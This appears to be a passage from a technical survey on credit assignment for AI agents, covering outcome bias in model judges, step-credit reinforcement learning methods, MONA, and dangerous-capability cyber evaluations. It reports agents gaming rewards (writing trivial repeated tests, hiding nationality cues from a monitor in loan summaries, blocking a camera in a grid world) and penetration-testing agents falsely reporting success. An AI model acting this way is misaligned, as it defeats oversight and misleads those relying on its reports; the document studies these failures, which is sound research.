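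A judge can score well for the wrong reason if the labels follow a pattern. Canale and Soulis cite an analysis by Naagarajan and Streif in which always naming the last step was correct 67 to 96 percent of the time on existing benchmarks. On failures where replay could confirm the decisive step, the same rule did little better than chance.

### Testing a diagnosis by repairing the run

When the system can still run, an evaluator can test a diagnosis without labels by checking whether acting on it fixes the failure. DoVer does this by splitting a failed run into attempts, identifying a suspected error in each, rewriting the plan or instruction at that point, and running the system from there three times.

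| Tasks | Edited attempts | Reruns that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench tasks from Who&When | 72 | 17.6% |
| GAIA tasks from Who&When | 99 | 17.6% |
| Other GAIA tasks, easiest level | 63 | 27.5% |
| Math problems, with a different agent program | 198 | 49.0% |

Ma and colleagues summarize the first three rows as 18 to 28 percent, but they ran no placebo reruns for comparison. Canale and Soulis cite a different data set in which unguided reruns repaired 6.9 percent of failures. If the rate were similar here, more than a third of the repairs in DoVer's 17.6 percent would have happened without the diagnosis.

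A failed repair is often uninformative too. On the GAIA tasks from Who&When, the reruns supported 16 percent of the diagnoses and refuted 21 percent. Another 5 percent led to progress without success, and 58 percent were inconclusive, frequently because the agents didn't or couldn't carry out the new instruction. In one inconclusive case, DoVer told an agent to jump to the bottom of a web page, but the agent had no tool for doing so. In a refuted case, DoVer attributed the failure to an agent's inability to find a file. The agent opened the file as instructed, as it had already done in the original run, and the run still failed.

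Ma and colleagues also found that several different edits can each repair the same run, so choosing the earliest step is only a convention. A repair also doesn't prove that the original step was a mistake, because a repair agent that is told where the fault is will rescue a run at almost any point, even just after a sensible action.

Canale and Soulis prevented the judge from passing on a plan by letting it replace one action and discarding any free text in that action. They tested 13 models on 62 failures averaging 66 steps. Grok 4.7 scored highest, raising the success rate by 51.3 percentage points over the placebo. No difference between any two models was significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and five of the failures weren't repaired by any model. Making one strong model intervene at the last step lowered its score by 17.1 points, although choosing the last step is a shortcut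 that works on labeled benchmarks.

### Knowing how the run ended

Every judge described so far knew that the run had failed. In one of the medical cases that Baron and Hershey used in 1988, a physician decides on a bypass operation that would relieve a man's pain and lengthen his life but that kills 8 percent of patients. The operation succeeds in one version and the man dies in the other, but the physician knew the same things in both. Participants rated such decisions on a seven-point scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). Those whom Baron and Hershey asked said that outcomes should not count, but outcomes still affected their ratings.

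*CoLFA* (2026) instructs a model judge to assess each action by the information available at that step. The judge's prompt also includes the right answer and the fact that the run failed.

Nakayashiki's experiment with lessons from chance failures comes closest to testing whether models can follow such an instruction. In it, a similar instruction only partly stopped models from avoiding the more reliable tool. However, the experiment measured the choices that followed from a lesson, not ratings of the decision itself.

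The attribution benchmarks can't fill the gap, because Who&When, Who&When Pro and TraceElephant contain only failures. A judge that always finds something to blame never raises a false alarm on them, and nobody learns what it would make of a bad decision that worked. The repair agent's runs fall into four groups:

| | Run succeeds | Run fails |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses first | 56% | 14% |
| Guesses a patch | 9% | 21% |

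A judge could ignore the opening and call it good whenever the run succeeded and bad whenever it failed. It would be right in 56 + 21 = 77 percent of runs, because good decisions usually go with good results. Adding successes to a benchmark therefore doesn't prevent a judge from scoring well this way. If the four groups were the same size, this judge would be right only half the time.

### A test with the outcome hidden

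A test of outcome bias could use replay to find out how good each decision was, and then show the judge transcripts that stop right after it:

1. Choose decision points from many tasks and rerun each one with two different actions. Keep the points where one action is clearly better, as diagnosing (0.80) is better than guessing (0.30).
2. Measure the effects again with fresh reruns, because picking large effects exaggerates them. With 60 reruns per action, the standard error for the repair example is about 0.08.
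3. For each action, save one continuation that succeeded and one that failed. Good and bad decisions then come with good and bad results equally often.
4. Cut the transcript just after the action. Show it to separate sessions of the judge with no outcome, with a note that the run succeeded, and with a note that it failed.
5. Have the judge estimate the chance of success after this action and after the alternative.

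Both notes are true, since each describes a real continuation. The difference between the judge's estimates under the two notes measures how much knowing the outcome changes its estimate. Comparing its estimates without a note to the replay figure, which is −0.50 for guessing instead of diagnosing, shows how well it can judge a decision on its merits. A fourth version with the complete transcript would show whether reading the later steps brings the judge's estimate closer to that figure or further from it.

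An outcome can be legitimate evidence about a decision, and the test has to allow for this. Suppose a judge thinks an opening's success rate is equally likely to be 80 percent or 30 percent. Its estimate should be 55 percent before it hears the result, 66 percent after a success and 41 percent after a failure, so even an unbiased judge would show a gap of 25 points. The evaluator should therefore tell the judge that every action in the test is paired with one success and one failure. The note reporting the outcome then carries no information about the decision, and a judge that still follows it is making a mistake.

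If the judge calls a decision good 60 percent of the time with a note reporting success and 45 percent with a note reporting failure, detecting the difference takes about 170 judgments with each note. Using the same decisions with both notes should reduce the number needed. The judgments need to cover many different decisions, since 170 judgments of one decision would measure the judge's reaction to a single case.

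Parts of this design already exist. In *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?*, Jin, Du and colleagues (2026) labeled each failed run with the reason it failed, and finalized the label before looking at how the same task turned out under other conditions. An independent judge then checked the labels. When the judge didn't reproduce the labels for one of the nine benchmarks, they dropped that benchmark from the analysis of failure types.

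Canale and Soulis come closer with a second track of their benchmark. A supervising model is shown a recorded run step by step, without the ending, and may replace one action just before that action takes irreversible effect. They mixed 25 successful runs in with the 62 failures, so needless interventions count against the supervisor. GPT-6.1 Sol was one of the best models at explaining failures afterwards but the weakest of five supervisors. It scored 14.5 points lower as a supervisor than it did on the same runs with the full log.

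The drop can't be attributed to outcome knowledge alone, because the supervisor also had less of the log to read and fewer places to intervene. The transcripts may also have revealed the outcome. One agent produced 18 of the 25 successful runs and none of the failures, so a supervisor that recognized its style could guess how a run would end. In a test built from paired continuations, the same agent produces both the good and bad results from the same starting point, and the transcript shown to the judge stops before they diverge.

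## Using attributions as rewards

Developers can also use an attribution to train the agent. Reinforcement learning makes actions with positive credit more likely and actions with negative credit less likely, so errors in the credit change how the agent behaves.

### One score for every step

In the simplest kind of training, the agent attempts a task several times, and every step of an attempt is credited with that attempt's score minus the average score. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used method, also divides by the standard deviation of the scores. Without that division, every step of the repair run gets 1 − 0.65 = +0.35. The guess therefore gets the same credit as the careful fix, although the guess has a decision effect of −0.35 and the fix has one of +0.20.

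Averaged over many runs, the credit for guessing equals the decision effect. Of the runs that begin with a guess, 30 percent succeed and the guess gets +0.35, while 70 percent fail and it gets −0.65. The average is 0.3 × 0.35 + 0.7 × (−0.65) = −0.35.

After the error message, a careful fix gets 0.90 − 0.65 = +0.25 on average and a hasty one gets 0.40 − 0.65 = −0.25. Both figures are 0.05 above the decision effects, because the guess and the message together had already raised the agent's chances from 0.65 to 0.70. This error does no harm on average because it is the same for both actions, and training can't make both more likely at once.

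Better attribution therefore reduces the noise in training without changing its goal. Estimating the average outcome-based credit for a guess with a standard error of 0.1 takes 21 guesses, or about 70 runs. The careful fix after the message occurs in only 3.6 percent of runs, so estimating its credit with the same precision takes about 250 runs. A trainer who knew the decision effects would need to see each action only once. The savings could be larger in longer runs, because the outcome-based credit for each step also includes the effects of luck and mistakes at all the other steps.

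### How trainers estimate step credit

Zhang's survey of credit assignment covers 56 methods published between January 2024 and July 2026, 31 of which apply at least partly to agents. Most of the agent methods discussed here compare runs that pass through the same state, train a critic, ask a judge, or use a known answer to assess earlier decisions.

#### Comparing actions from the same state

When several attempts at a task reach the same state, a trainer can compare what followed each action there without extra runs. GiGPO, a method from 2025, finds shared states by matching the environment's observations. It credits an action with the score that followed it minus the average for that state, then adds the credit for the whole run. It discounts the score, so a success counts for less the more steps it takes.

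Each credit still depends on what happened later in a single run. *AdaStep* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from WebShop, a simulated online store. The agent had to buy meat snacks of a certain flavor in a pack of three. Two runs correctly chose the flavor on the same page, but one finished in 8 steps while the other went back through the search results and took 23. GiGPO gave the same click a credit of +3.33 in the 8-step run and −1.51 in the 23-step run.

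AdaStep shrinks the step credit when later events dominate the result. It multiplies the credit by

weight = variance of Q between actions / total variance of the score from that state

If visits to the state are independent, this weight minimizes the average squared error of the credit. For the repair agent, the weight would be 0.23 at the opening and 0.29 at the choice between a careful and a hasty fix. In the snack example, the two credits become +1.07 and +0.35.

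The table shows success rates in percent for two base models, with 7 billion and 1.7 billion parameters. The ALFWorld tasks are the same kinds as the training tasks.

| Method | Step credit | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 7B | ALFWorld, 1.7B | WebShop, 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | None | 80.5 | 66.1 | 71.1 | 38.8 |
| PPO | Learned critic | 43.2 | 68.7 | 45.6 | 61.1 |
| GiGPO | Shared states | 92.7 | 77.6 | 71.1 | 64.6 |
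| HGPO | Shared states, several groupings | 94.8 | 78.5 | 71.4 | 43.4 |
| AdaStep | Shared states, weighted | 97.7 | 82.4 | 73.7 | 65.2 |

AdaStep can calculate its weight for a state only if the runs took at least two different actions there, each at least twice. In other states where results vary, it keeps the full step credit, and much of its advantage over GiGPO depends on this choice. When Wang and colleagues used the average weight in those states instead, the 7B model's success rate on WebShop fell to 77.0 percent, slightly below GiGPO's. When they dropped the step credit in those states, the model's ALFWorld result fell to 92.2 percent, also just below GiGPO's.

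At 3,666 shared states from WebShop, AdaStep's credits were closer to estimates from held-out samples than GiGPO's were. This is better evidence of accurate attribution than a higher success rate, which could have other causes.

Failed runs all score zero, so GiGPO gives the same step credit to every action they took from a given state. *PGPO* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes two failed attempts to heat a mug and put it in a cabinet. Standing at the closed cabinet, one agent opened it, while the other chose to go to the cabinet, where it already was. PGPO distinguishes these actions by the states they led to. For each action, it takes the average score of all visits to the next state and subtracts the average for the current state. This difference estimates the change in value in the skill-and-luck identity, so it includes the environment's luck as well as the decision effect.

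#### GraphGPO

GraphGPO, which Cheng, He and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Beyond Trajectory-Level Attribution*, goes further in combining runs:

1. Merge identical states from all attempts at a task into one graph, with an arrow for each action.
2. Find the shortest route from each state to success, using arrows from any of the attempts.
3. Reward each action with r × ω^(d + c), where r is the reward for success, d is the distance from the next state to success, c is the cost of the action (1 in the experiments), and ω is between 0 and 1.
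4. Compare this reward with those of other actions from the same state, and add the whole-run credit.

A useful step in a failed run can now earn credit if another run succeeded from the state that step led to.

Cheng and colleagues estimate that 65.3 percent of steps in successful runs do not advance the task, while 22.0 percent of steps in failed runs do advance it. These figures come from early training on ALFWorld, with eight attempts per task and at most 50 steps per attempt. An agent at that stage probably wanders more than a trained one. The paper gives no explicit rule for which steps count as progress, though the obvious one would be whether a step shortens the route to success in the graph. A step that makes no progress isn't necessarily a mistake, since an agent may have good reason to look in a drawer that turns out to be empty.

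The next table gives success rates for small models, with 1.5 billion parameters for the first two tasks and 3 billion for Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle.

| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 77.9 | 71.4 | 67.1 |
| GiGPO | 90.9 | 73.8 | 76.9 |
| GraphGPO | 92.7 | 78.7 | 87.0 |

GraphGPO also learned from fewer samples, as better attribution should allow. On ALFWorld, it reached a comparable success rate about 30 training steps before GiGPO and 110 before GRPO. The graph calculations added only 0.04 percent to the computing time.

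Methods other than better step credit can also produce such gains. Resampling whenever all eight attempts at a task had the same result raised GiGPO's success rate on WebShop from 73.8 to 81.3 percent, more than switching to GraphGPO did, though it required extra runs. Combining resampling with GraphGPO gave 85.7 percent.

The shortest route to success may have worked only by luck. Suppose that guessing and then making a careful fix takes two steps, while diagnosing and fixing takes five. Once a single run has succeeded through the guess and the error message, the graph puts that route closer to success. GraphGPO would then give the guess in that run more credit than a diagnosis, even if diagnosing works far more often. Cheng and colleagues' proof that their credits favor the better action covers only environments without chance events. *Gated-BEPO* (2026) adds that such optimistic distances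 can be unreliable when different states look alike, because the graph then joins routes that don't connect.

#### Learned critics

A trainer that uses a learned critic credits each action by how much the results that follow exceed the critic's prediction. The standard method of this kind, PPO (proximal policy optimization), trains the critic alongside the agent, which takes extra memory and computation.

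The evidence on critics is inconsistent. In Wang and colleagues' tests with the 1.7B model, PPO beat GRPO by 22 percentage points on WebShop but lost to it by 26 on ALFWorld. With the same 7B model, Wang and colleagues report 43.2 percent for PPO on ALFWorld, while Cheng and colleagues list 80.4 percent, a figure they copied from the GiGPO paper, which used a version of ALFWorld that gives agents less information. Differences this large suggest that the set-up matters at least as much as the choice between critics and groups. In the tests of C3, using four fresh continuations per message to rank messages worked much better than using a critic.

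#### Judges and hindsight

A language model's verdict on each step can also serve as a reward. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes CriticSearch, another hindsight method, in which a judge scores an agent's searches after the run, using the full transcript and the right answer. According to *Contextual Credit Policy Optimization* (2026), TRACE instead bases each turn's reward on the probability that a fixed model assigns to the known right answer.

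Knowing the answer helps identify which search found the important fact, but it can also make a lucky search look well chosen. Judges that read transcripts often blame the wrong step even when they have the answer. Zhang treats critics' and judges' scores as proxies for causal credit unless someone has checked them against reruns.

*Targeting Pivotal Decisions* builds that check into its method, PROVER. The judge only picks which part of the run to examine, and fresh continuations from there determine the credit. A bad pick wastes some computation, but the trainer doesn't have to trust the judge's opinion of the action.

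### When step rewards change the goal

A developer may want to reward progress without changing which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed that this is possible if the extra reward for moving from state *s* to state *s′* has the form

F(s, a, s′) = γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

In this method, called potential-based shaping, the potential Φ is any fixed function that assigns a number to each state, and γ is the discount factor for later rewards.

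With γ = 1, the intermediate potentials cancel when the rewards along a run are added up, just as the intermediate values do in the skill-and-luck identity. If the potential is zero at the end of every run, the rewards sum to −Φ(start), whatever the agent does. Suppose the potential in the repair example is the agent's own value. The guess and the message together earn 0.70 − 0.65 = +0.05, the careful fix earns +0.20, and the end of the run earns −0.90. Adding the score of 1 gives a total of 0.35. Every run's total is its score minus 0.65, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

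A plain bonus for good behavior has no such guarantee. If each diagnostic command earns 0.05 and a run can have 50 steps, an agent that only runs diagnostic commands gets 2.5. An agent that repairs the fault after four commands gets 1.2, which is 1 for the repair plus 0.2 in bonuses. In an early experiment with this kind of bonus, a program learning to ride a bicycle toward a goal rode in circles because that kept earning the bonus. With a fixed potential and γ = 1, riding in a circle earns no net bonus because the ride ends where it began. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known failures of reward design to bonuses that were not differences in potential.

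The guarantee is also easy to lose. PGPO uses differences in potential, but it re-estimates the potentials from each batch of runs and rescales the differences within each state, so Zheng and colleagues present the result as a training signal without the guarantee. Even where the guarantee holds, it covers only the best policy, and limited training may produce a different one.

#### Looking careful

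Rewards from a judge are usually bonuses for actions. If the judge rewards steps that look careful, an agent can get a higher reward by writing a convincing diagnosis than by investigating the problem. A long explanation before a guess may get the same bonus as a real investigation, and the judge can't correct this if it can't distinguish the two.

One remedy is to have a fixed judge rate situations, reward the agent only for changes in the rating, and set the rating at the end to zero. An agent that gains 0.3 with an empty explanation then loses the 0.3 later in the run. This works only if the trainer counts that loss against the explanation. If each step gets credit only for its own change in rating, the loss falls on a later step and the trainer still rewards the empty explanation.

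#### Biased values

Critics can cause the same problem without any deception. Suppose a critic estimates the chance of success at 0.65 before the agent guesses at a patch and 0.80 afterward, because patched code resembles finished work, but the true chance after the guess is 0.30. A trainer who uses only the immediate change in predicted value credits the guess with 0.80 − 0.65 = +0.15, so guessing becomes more common. The later steps together lose 0.50 more than they should, so the penalty for the guess falls on the wrong decisions.

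If the trainer instead credits the guess with the final score minus the value before the guess, the credit is correct on average despite the critic's error, but much noisier. A critic that keeps learning should eventually correct its estimate, but by then the agent's behavior may have changed.

#### Exploration that pays late

Accurate credit can discourage an approach that the agent hasn't yet learned to use. Early in training, the repair agent might succeed only 20 percent of the time after diagnosing, because it doesn't know how to fix the faults it finds. Guessing, which succeeds 30 percent of the time, would then be the better choice, so training would make diagnosing rarer before the agent has had the practice that would raise its success rate to 80 percent. Outcome rewards have the same effect on average, so removing noise does not solve this problem.

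Small samples make the problem worse. In a group of eight repair runs, about two guess a patch and get no error message. There is a 64 percent chance that both fail, which makes that state look hopeless even though the agent succeeds from it in one run out of five. For this reason, GraphGPO limits the penalty by treating a state with no known route to success as only one step farther from success than the most distant state that has one.

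### Rewarding foresight instead of results

Potential-based shaping preserves the best policy even when that policy exploits a flaw in the score, and less noise only helps the agent find the flaw sooner. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose changing what the agent optimizes. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. At each step, the two kinds of training maximize different sums:

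- ordinary reinforcement learning: this step's reward + the expected rewards of all later steps
- MONA: this step's reward + an overseer's approval of this step

The approval is the overseer's prediction of how useful the action will be, made without seeing the outcome. An overseer of the repair agent would approve of diagnosing first, and the agent would get no extra reward for a guess that happened to work.

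MONA is designed to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent combines several steps to earn a high reward in a way its designers would not want. Human overseers may be unable to recognize such a plan even when they see all of it. Under MONA, an early step earns nothing for making a later trick possible, so training gives the agent no reason to prepare one, even if the overseer couldn't detect it.

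#### The experiments

Farquhar and colleagues built three environments that allowed such tricks. In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A judge rewarded tests for being valid and correct but ignored how much of the problem they covered. Both kinds of training used the same rewards and differed only in whether the reward for the code also counted toward the step of writing the tests.

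Under ordinary training, the agent learned to write the same trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, it tested a list that was already in order and wrote code that returned its input unchanged. It got a higher measured reward than the agent trained with MONA but did worse on separate, high-quality tests. The judge's reward for each step did not prevent the trivial tests, because every one was correct.

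In the second environment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan using only the rewritten text. The data were rigged so that nationality predicted the right answer every time and cash flow predicted it 70 percent of the time. A right answer earned +1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignores nationality can average at most 0.4.

The ordinarily trained agent scored above 0.4 while a monitor found almost no mention of nationality. It had learned to describe the same finances more favorably for Welsh applicants than for English ones. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, its performance dropped sharply. The agent trained with MONA scored about 0.4, and the swap did not change its score.

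A mistake in one experiment suggests that the monitor did not teach the agent to hide the information. The researchers reversed the monitor's sign and so rewarded mentions of nationality. The agent still used the hidden signal, probably because the model already tended not to mention nationality.

The third environment was a small grid where an agent earned a point for each box it pushed into a hole. A camera ended the run after the first box, but the agent could block the camera's view with the other box and then push in both. Agents that planned only one step ahead, given good approval feedback, pushed in one box as intended. Agents that planned further ahead learned to block the camera.

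The results from a fourth environment, where agents bid against each other in auctions, were inconclusive. The researchers expected ordinary training to produce collusion, but the agents only experimented with it and then went back to competing.

#### Approval based on results

In another version of the loan experiment, a fixed copy of the model finished the task from each summary, and the score of its decision served as the approval. The hidden signal came back, because the copy also responded to the tone of the summary.

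Credit from reruns is this kind of approval. It measures an action's effect more accurately than an overseer's forecast does, so it also rewards an action whose effect comes from a trick. Developers should prefer reruns if they trust the score, but otherwise they have a reason to accept a less accurate forecast.

#### The cost in performance

MONA can't teach a good plan whose value the overseer doesn't see. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts at first thought it was a blunder, so an overseer would not have approved it. Similarly, suppose the repair agent could learn an unusual method that works 95 percent of the time, but the overseer expected it to work 20 percent of the time. The agent would go on diagnosing and succeed 80 percent of the time.

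The loss depends on the quality of the approval. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds the best policy if the approval equals the true value of the next state under the best policy. If it equals the value under an expert's policy, the trained agent does at least as well as the expert. In the repair example, the reference agent's values are 0.60 after diagnosing and 0.40 after guessing. If the approval followed these values, the trained agent would always diagnose and would succeed at least 60 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for the reference agent.

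These proofs assume perfect optimization. In the grid, adding noise to the approval forced the agent to plan further ahead to solve the task, which brought it closer to the point where it learned to block the camera. The two experiments with language models had only two steps each, so they give little evidence about the drawback in a run of 50 or 100 steps.

MONA also doesn't prevent tricks that fit into a single step. In the programming task, the agent could still write code that recognizes the test inputs and returns the expected outputs. The agent has an incentive to make an action sound better to the overseer than it is. Shorter steps make tricks easier to spot, but they require more judgments from the overseer.

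In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised developers not to use MONA for the systems of the time and to improve their monitoring first. They made an exception for cases where even rare hidden failures are unacceptable and the developer doesn't trust the monitor to catch them all.

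## Using attributions in dangerous-capability evaluations

Developers and governments test whether AI models could help cause severe harm, for instance by carrying out cyberattacks. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), dangerous-capability evaluations aim to find out whether a model is approaching or has passed a level of ability that makes such harm possible. Evaluators can't test the harm itself, so they use substitute tasks that call for similar abilities.

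An agent can fail a task in a dangerous-capability evaluation for a reason that someone else could easily remove, such as a missing program. The developer may then release a model that is more dangerous than it looked. An agent can also succeed through a coincidence that would rarely happen again, which may lead the developer to hold back a fairly harmless model.

Judgments about a model's risk can depend heavily on these measurements. METR, a nonprofit that studies advanced AI agents, reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models of July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment (acting on goals their developers didn't intend). In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or training. They worked only from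 Anthropic's internal report.

That reason gets weaker as models improve. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also rates the catastrophic risk from the July models as low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research. According to *Safety Cases* (2024), an argument that a model is incapable of harm needs a large margin of safety, because better tools can add abilities after release.

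### A task with five stages

Suppose an agent has to pass five stages in order, with success rates of 0.9, 0.5, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.7. If the stages are independent, it completes the task with probability 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.7 ≈ 0.05.

| Stage | Success rate | Runs that reach it | Runs that fail there | Overall success if it never failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 100% | 10% | 5.6% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 90% | 45% | 10.1% |
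| 3 | 0.8 | 45% | 9% | 6.3% |
| 4 | 0.2 | 36% | 29% | 25.2% |
| 5 | 0.7 | 7% | 2% | 7.2% |

Stage 4 is a bigger obstacle than stage 2, where the most runs fail. It stops fewer runs only because few reach it. Raising its success rate from 0.2 to 0.6 would triple the overall success rate to 15 percent, so one better tool could make this agent much more dangerous.

Ten full runs would probably reveal none of this. There is about a 60 percent chance (0.95¹⁰) that all ten fail, and on average fewer than one reaches stage 5.

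Ten failures also leave a wide range of possible success rates. The upper limit at 95 percent confidence is the rate *p* at which ten failures in a row would happen 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05, so p = 0.26

An agent that succeeds one time in four could therefore produce this result. It takes 59 runs without a success to lower the upper limit to 5 percent, and 299 to lower it to 1 percent.

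### Scoring milestones

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives models partial credit for unfinished cyberattacks by counting the steps they complete. It built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, so its seven failed attempts averaged about 18. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

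Partial credit lets evaluators measure trends before any model succeeds. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on this network and on a 7-step attack on a simulated industrial control system. Performance rose by a similar amount each time the computing budget grew by the same factor, with no sign of leveling off.

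However, the average number of steps completed is a poor guide to how close an agent is to finishing. In the five-stage example, the agent passes 1.83 stages on average. Making stage 1 perfect increases this average to 2.04, and raising stage 4's success rate to 0.6 increases it to 2.08. The two improvements have almost the same effect on the average, but the first raises the overall success rate to 5.6 percent and the second raises it to 15 percent. Early stages count for more in the average because more runs reach them. Measuring each stage's success rate only among the runs that reach it avoids this problem.

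Milestones need checking too. In *From Assistant to Agent*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested three programs for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses. They ran each program with two models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1, three times on each of 20 tasks with publicly known flaws, for 360 runs in total.

The agents reported success in 132 runs, but Yu and colleagues accepted only 69 of these after reading the transcripts. Some agents had misjudged whether they were finished, and others had guessed the requested evidence or reached it by an invalid route. An evaluator who trusted the agents' reports would have recorded a success rate of 37 percent instead of 19 percent.

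They calculated partial credit by dividing the number of milestones an agent had validly completed by the total number in the task. They accepted any method that led to the same state, so an agent lost no credit for using an unexpected tool. Repeated or irrelevant actions earned no credit.

### Fixable and real failures

A failure is fixable if someone could remove its cause without improving the model, for example by installing a program or allowing more time. A real failure remains after such changes. Users can make these changes after release, so an evaluator who treats fixable failures as evidence that the model lacks a capability will underestimate the risk.

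A limit on computation can cause failures that more computation would fix. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* caps models at 2.5 million tokens per task to compare models from different years, and notes that the cap understates what they can do. Under the cap, GPT-5.5 succeeded on every attempt at five of the six longest tasks. Without the cap, it also solved the sixth every time.

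An early failure can also hide whether an agent has a skill it would need later. Mythos Preview did not complete AISI's industrial attack, "Cooling Tower", but it failed in the part involving ordinary office computers, so AISI did not conclude that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment. AISI afterwards reported that a later version of the model finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. Starting the earlier version just after the office computers would have directly tested whether it had the industrial skills.

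Sometimes a model does so well that there are few failures to sort. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the model's release and could not set an upper limit on its abilities. The model occasionally misread subtle instructions, which clearer wording might fix. It also chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task, which looks more like a real failure because deciding what to measure is part of research. METR judged the model unlikely to be able to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but wanted more time and information for a firmer conclusion. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that such abilities were becoming harder to measure.

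Yu and colleagues come close to sorting failures systematically. They assigned each of the 291 failed runs one or more of nine causes. Some causes look fixable, such as assuming that the test machine has a program it lacks, while others look like real limits in the agent's capability, such as applying knowledge of a flaw to the wrong part of the system.

Sorting failed runs by cause depends on judgment, though. In a trial with 60 failed runs, two of the researchers agreed well on whether an agent had misidentified the target of the flaw (a chance-corrected agreement of 0.90). They agreed much less on whether it had misjudged what was installed (0.57) and whether it had failed to work out a valid procedure (0.59). Those are the two causes an evaluator would most need to tell apart. Language models that judge transcripts also often pick the wrong step as the cause of a failure.

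How an evaluator counts fixable failures can change the result a great deal. Suppose a missing program causes 40 percent of the agent's attempts at stage 4 to fail, which is half of its failures there.

| Treatment of the fixable failures | Stage 4 | Whole task |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 0.20 | 5% |
| Leave them out | 0.33 | 8% |
| Count them as successes | 0.60 | 15% |

Some of these attempts might still have failed for other reasons with the program installed, so counting them all as successes gives an upper limit. Evaluators can find out how many would have succeeded by installing the program and rerunning stage 4 from a saved state.

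### Estimating rare success

When an agent almost never completes a task, an evaluator can estimate its overall success rate by starting it at the beginning of each stage and multiplying the stages' success rates. In the five-stage example, ten attempts at each stage take about as much work as 18 full runs, if every stage takes the same amount of work. The stage attempts produce at least one success at every stage 89 percent of the time, while 18 full runs produce at least one complete success 61 percent of the time. The standard error of the overall rate is 4.1 percentage points with the stage attempts, compared with 5.2 with full runs. It falls to 3.4 if stage 4 gets 22 of the 50 attempts, stage 2 gets 11, and the other stages get four to seven each.

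Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced this milestone method in 2024. They also measured, in bits, how much help an expert had to give. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. A stage's difficulty can be expressed in bits too, as −log₂ of its success rate. By this measure, stage 4 accounts for 2.3 of the task's 4.3 bits, and stage 2 for 1.

Helping the agent past stage 4 would raise its overall success rate from 5 to 25 percent. It would also let the evaluator see many more attempts at stage 5, which the agent otherwise rarely reaches.

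*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) reexamined one of the 2024 results. Two early Gemini models had attempted a four-stage research task, ten times from the start of each stage, and had failed every time. Phuong and colleagues estimated that the chance of completing the whole task in one try was below 1 in 2,700, using a Bayesian method that assumed every success rate was equally likely beforehand.

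Without that assumption, one can find the highest success rates consistent with the 40 failures. At 97.5 percent confidence, the chance of a full success is highest when all four rates are 0.088, because (1 − 0.088)⁴⁰ = 0.025. If the stages are independent, that chance is 0.088⁴, or about 1 in 16,600.

But the stages may share a hidden cause of success, such as whether the model knows a certain software library. In the extreme case, an agent that passes one stage passes them all, and the upper limit is 8.8 percent. So the upper limit from the same 40 failures can vary by a factor of more than 1,000, depending on an assumption that the tests don't check.

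The limit also depends on what a failure costs the agent. If every failure sends it back to the start, *B* stage attempts at a task with *k* stages contain at most B − k + 1 places where an unbroken run of successes could begin. Therefore:

chance of completing the task ≤ (B − k + 1) × product of the stages' success rates

With four stages, this stays below 1 percent for up to 166 starting places, or 169 stage attempts. A more exact calculation by Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues raises the limit to 185. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same record supports only 10 attempts.

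The agent in the five-stage example needs about 55 stage attempts on average if each failure sends it back to the start, and about 11 if it can save its progress. Real tasks often let an agent keep some of its progress. An attacker who has obtained a password, for example, doesn't lose it when the next step fails.

Showing that an agent is safe over many attempts can therefore be impractical. With four stages and a million attempts, showing that the risk is at most 1 in 10,000 takes about 1,200 failed tests if the agent always starts over. If it keeps its progress, the number rises to about 16 million.

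All these figures assume that a prepared starting point is no harder than the situation an agent would reach on its own. That assumption can be false, because an agent that has done the earlier stages may have learned things the prepared files leave out. The agent may also find a route that skips a stage. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis by Højmark and colleagues, who found that milestone estimates can understate how often agents complete the whole task. An evaluator can check for this by including some full runs of tasks the agent sometimes completes.

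### Whether to remove luck

Correcting for luck makes it easier to compare models. The later version of Mythos Preview finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and the earlier version in 3 of 10, a difference that chance alone could easily produce. The corrections developed for poker could reduce the noise from random events in the simulated network, such as whether a service is available.

However, someone who can retry needs only one success. A model that succeeds in 2 percent of attempts will succeed at least once in 100 independent attempts with probability

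1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ = 0.87

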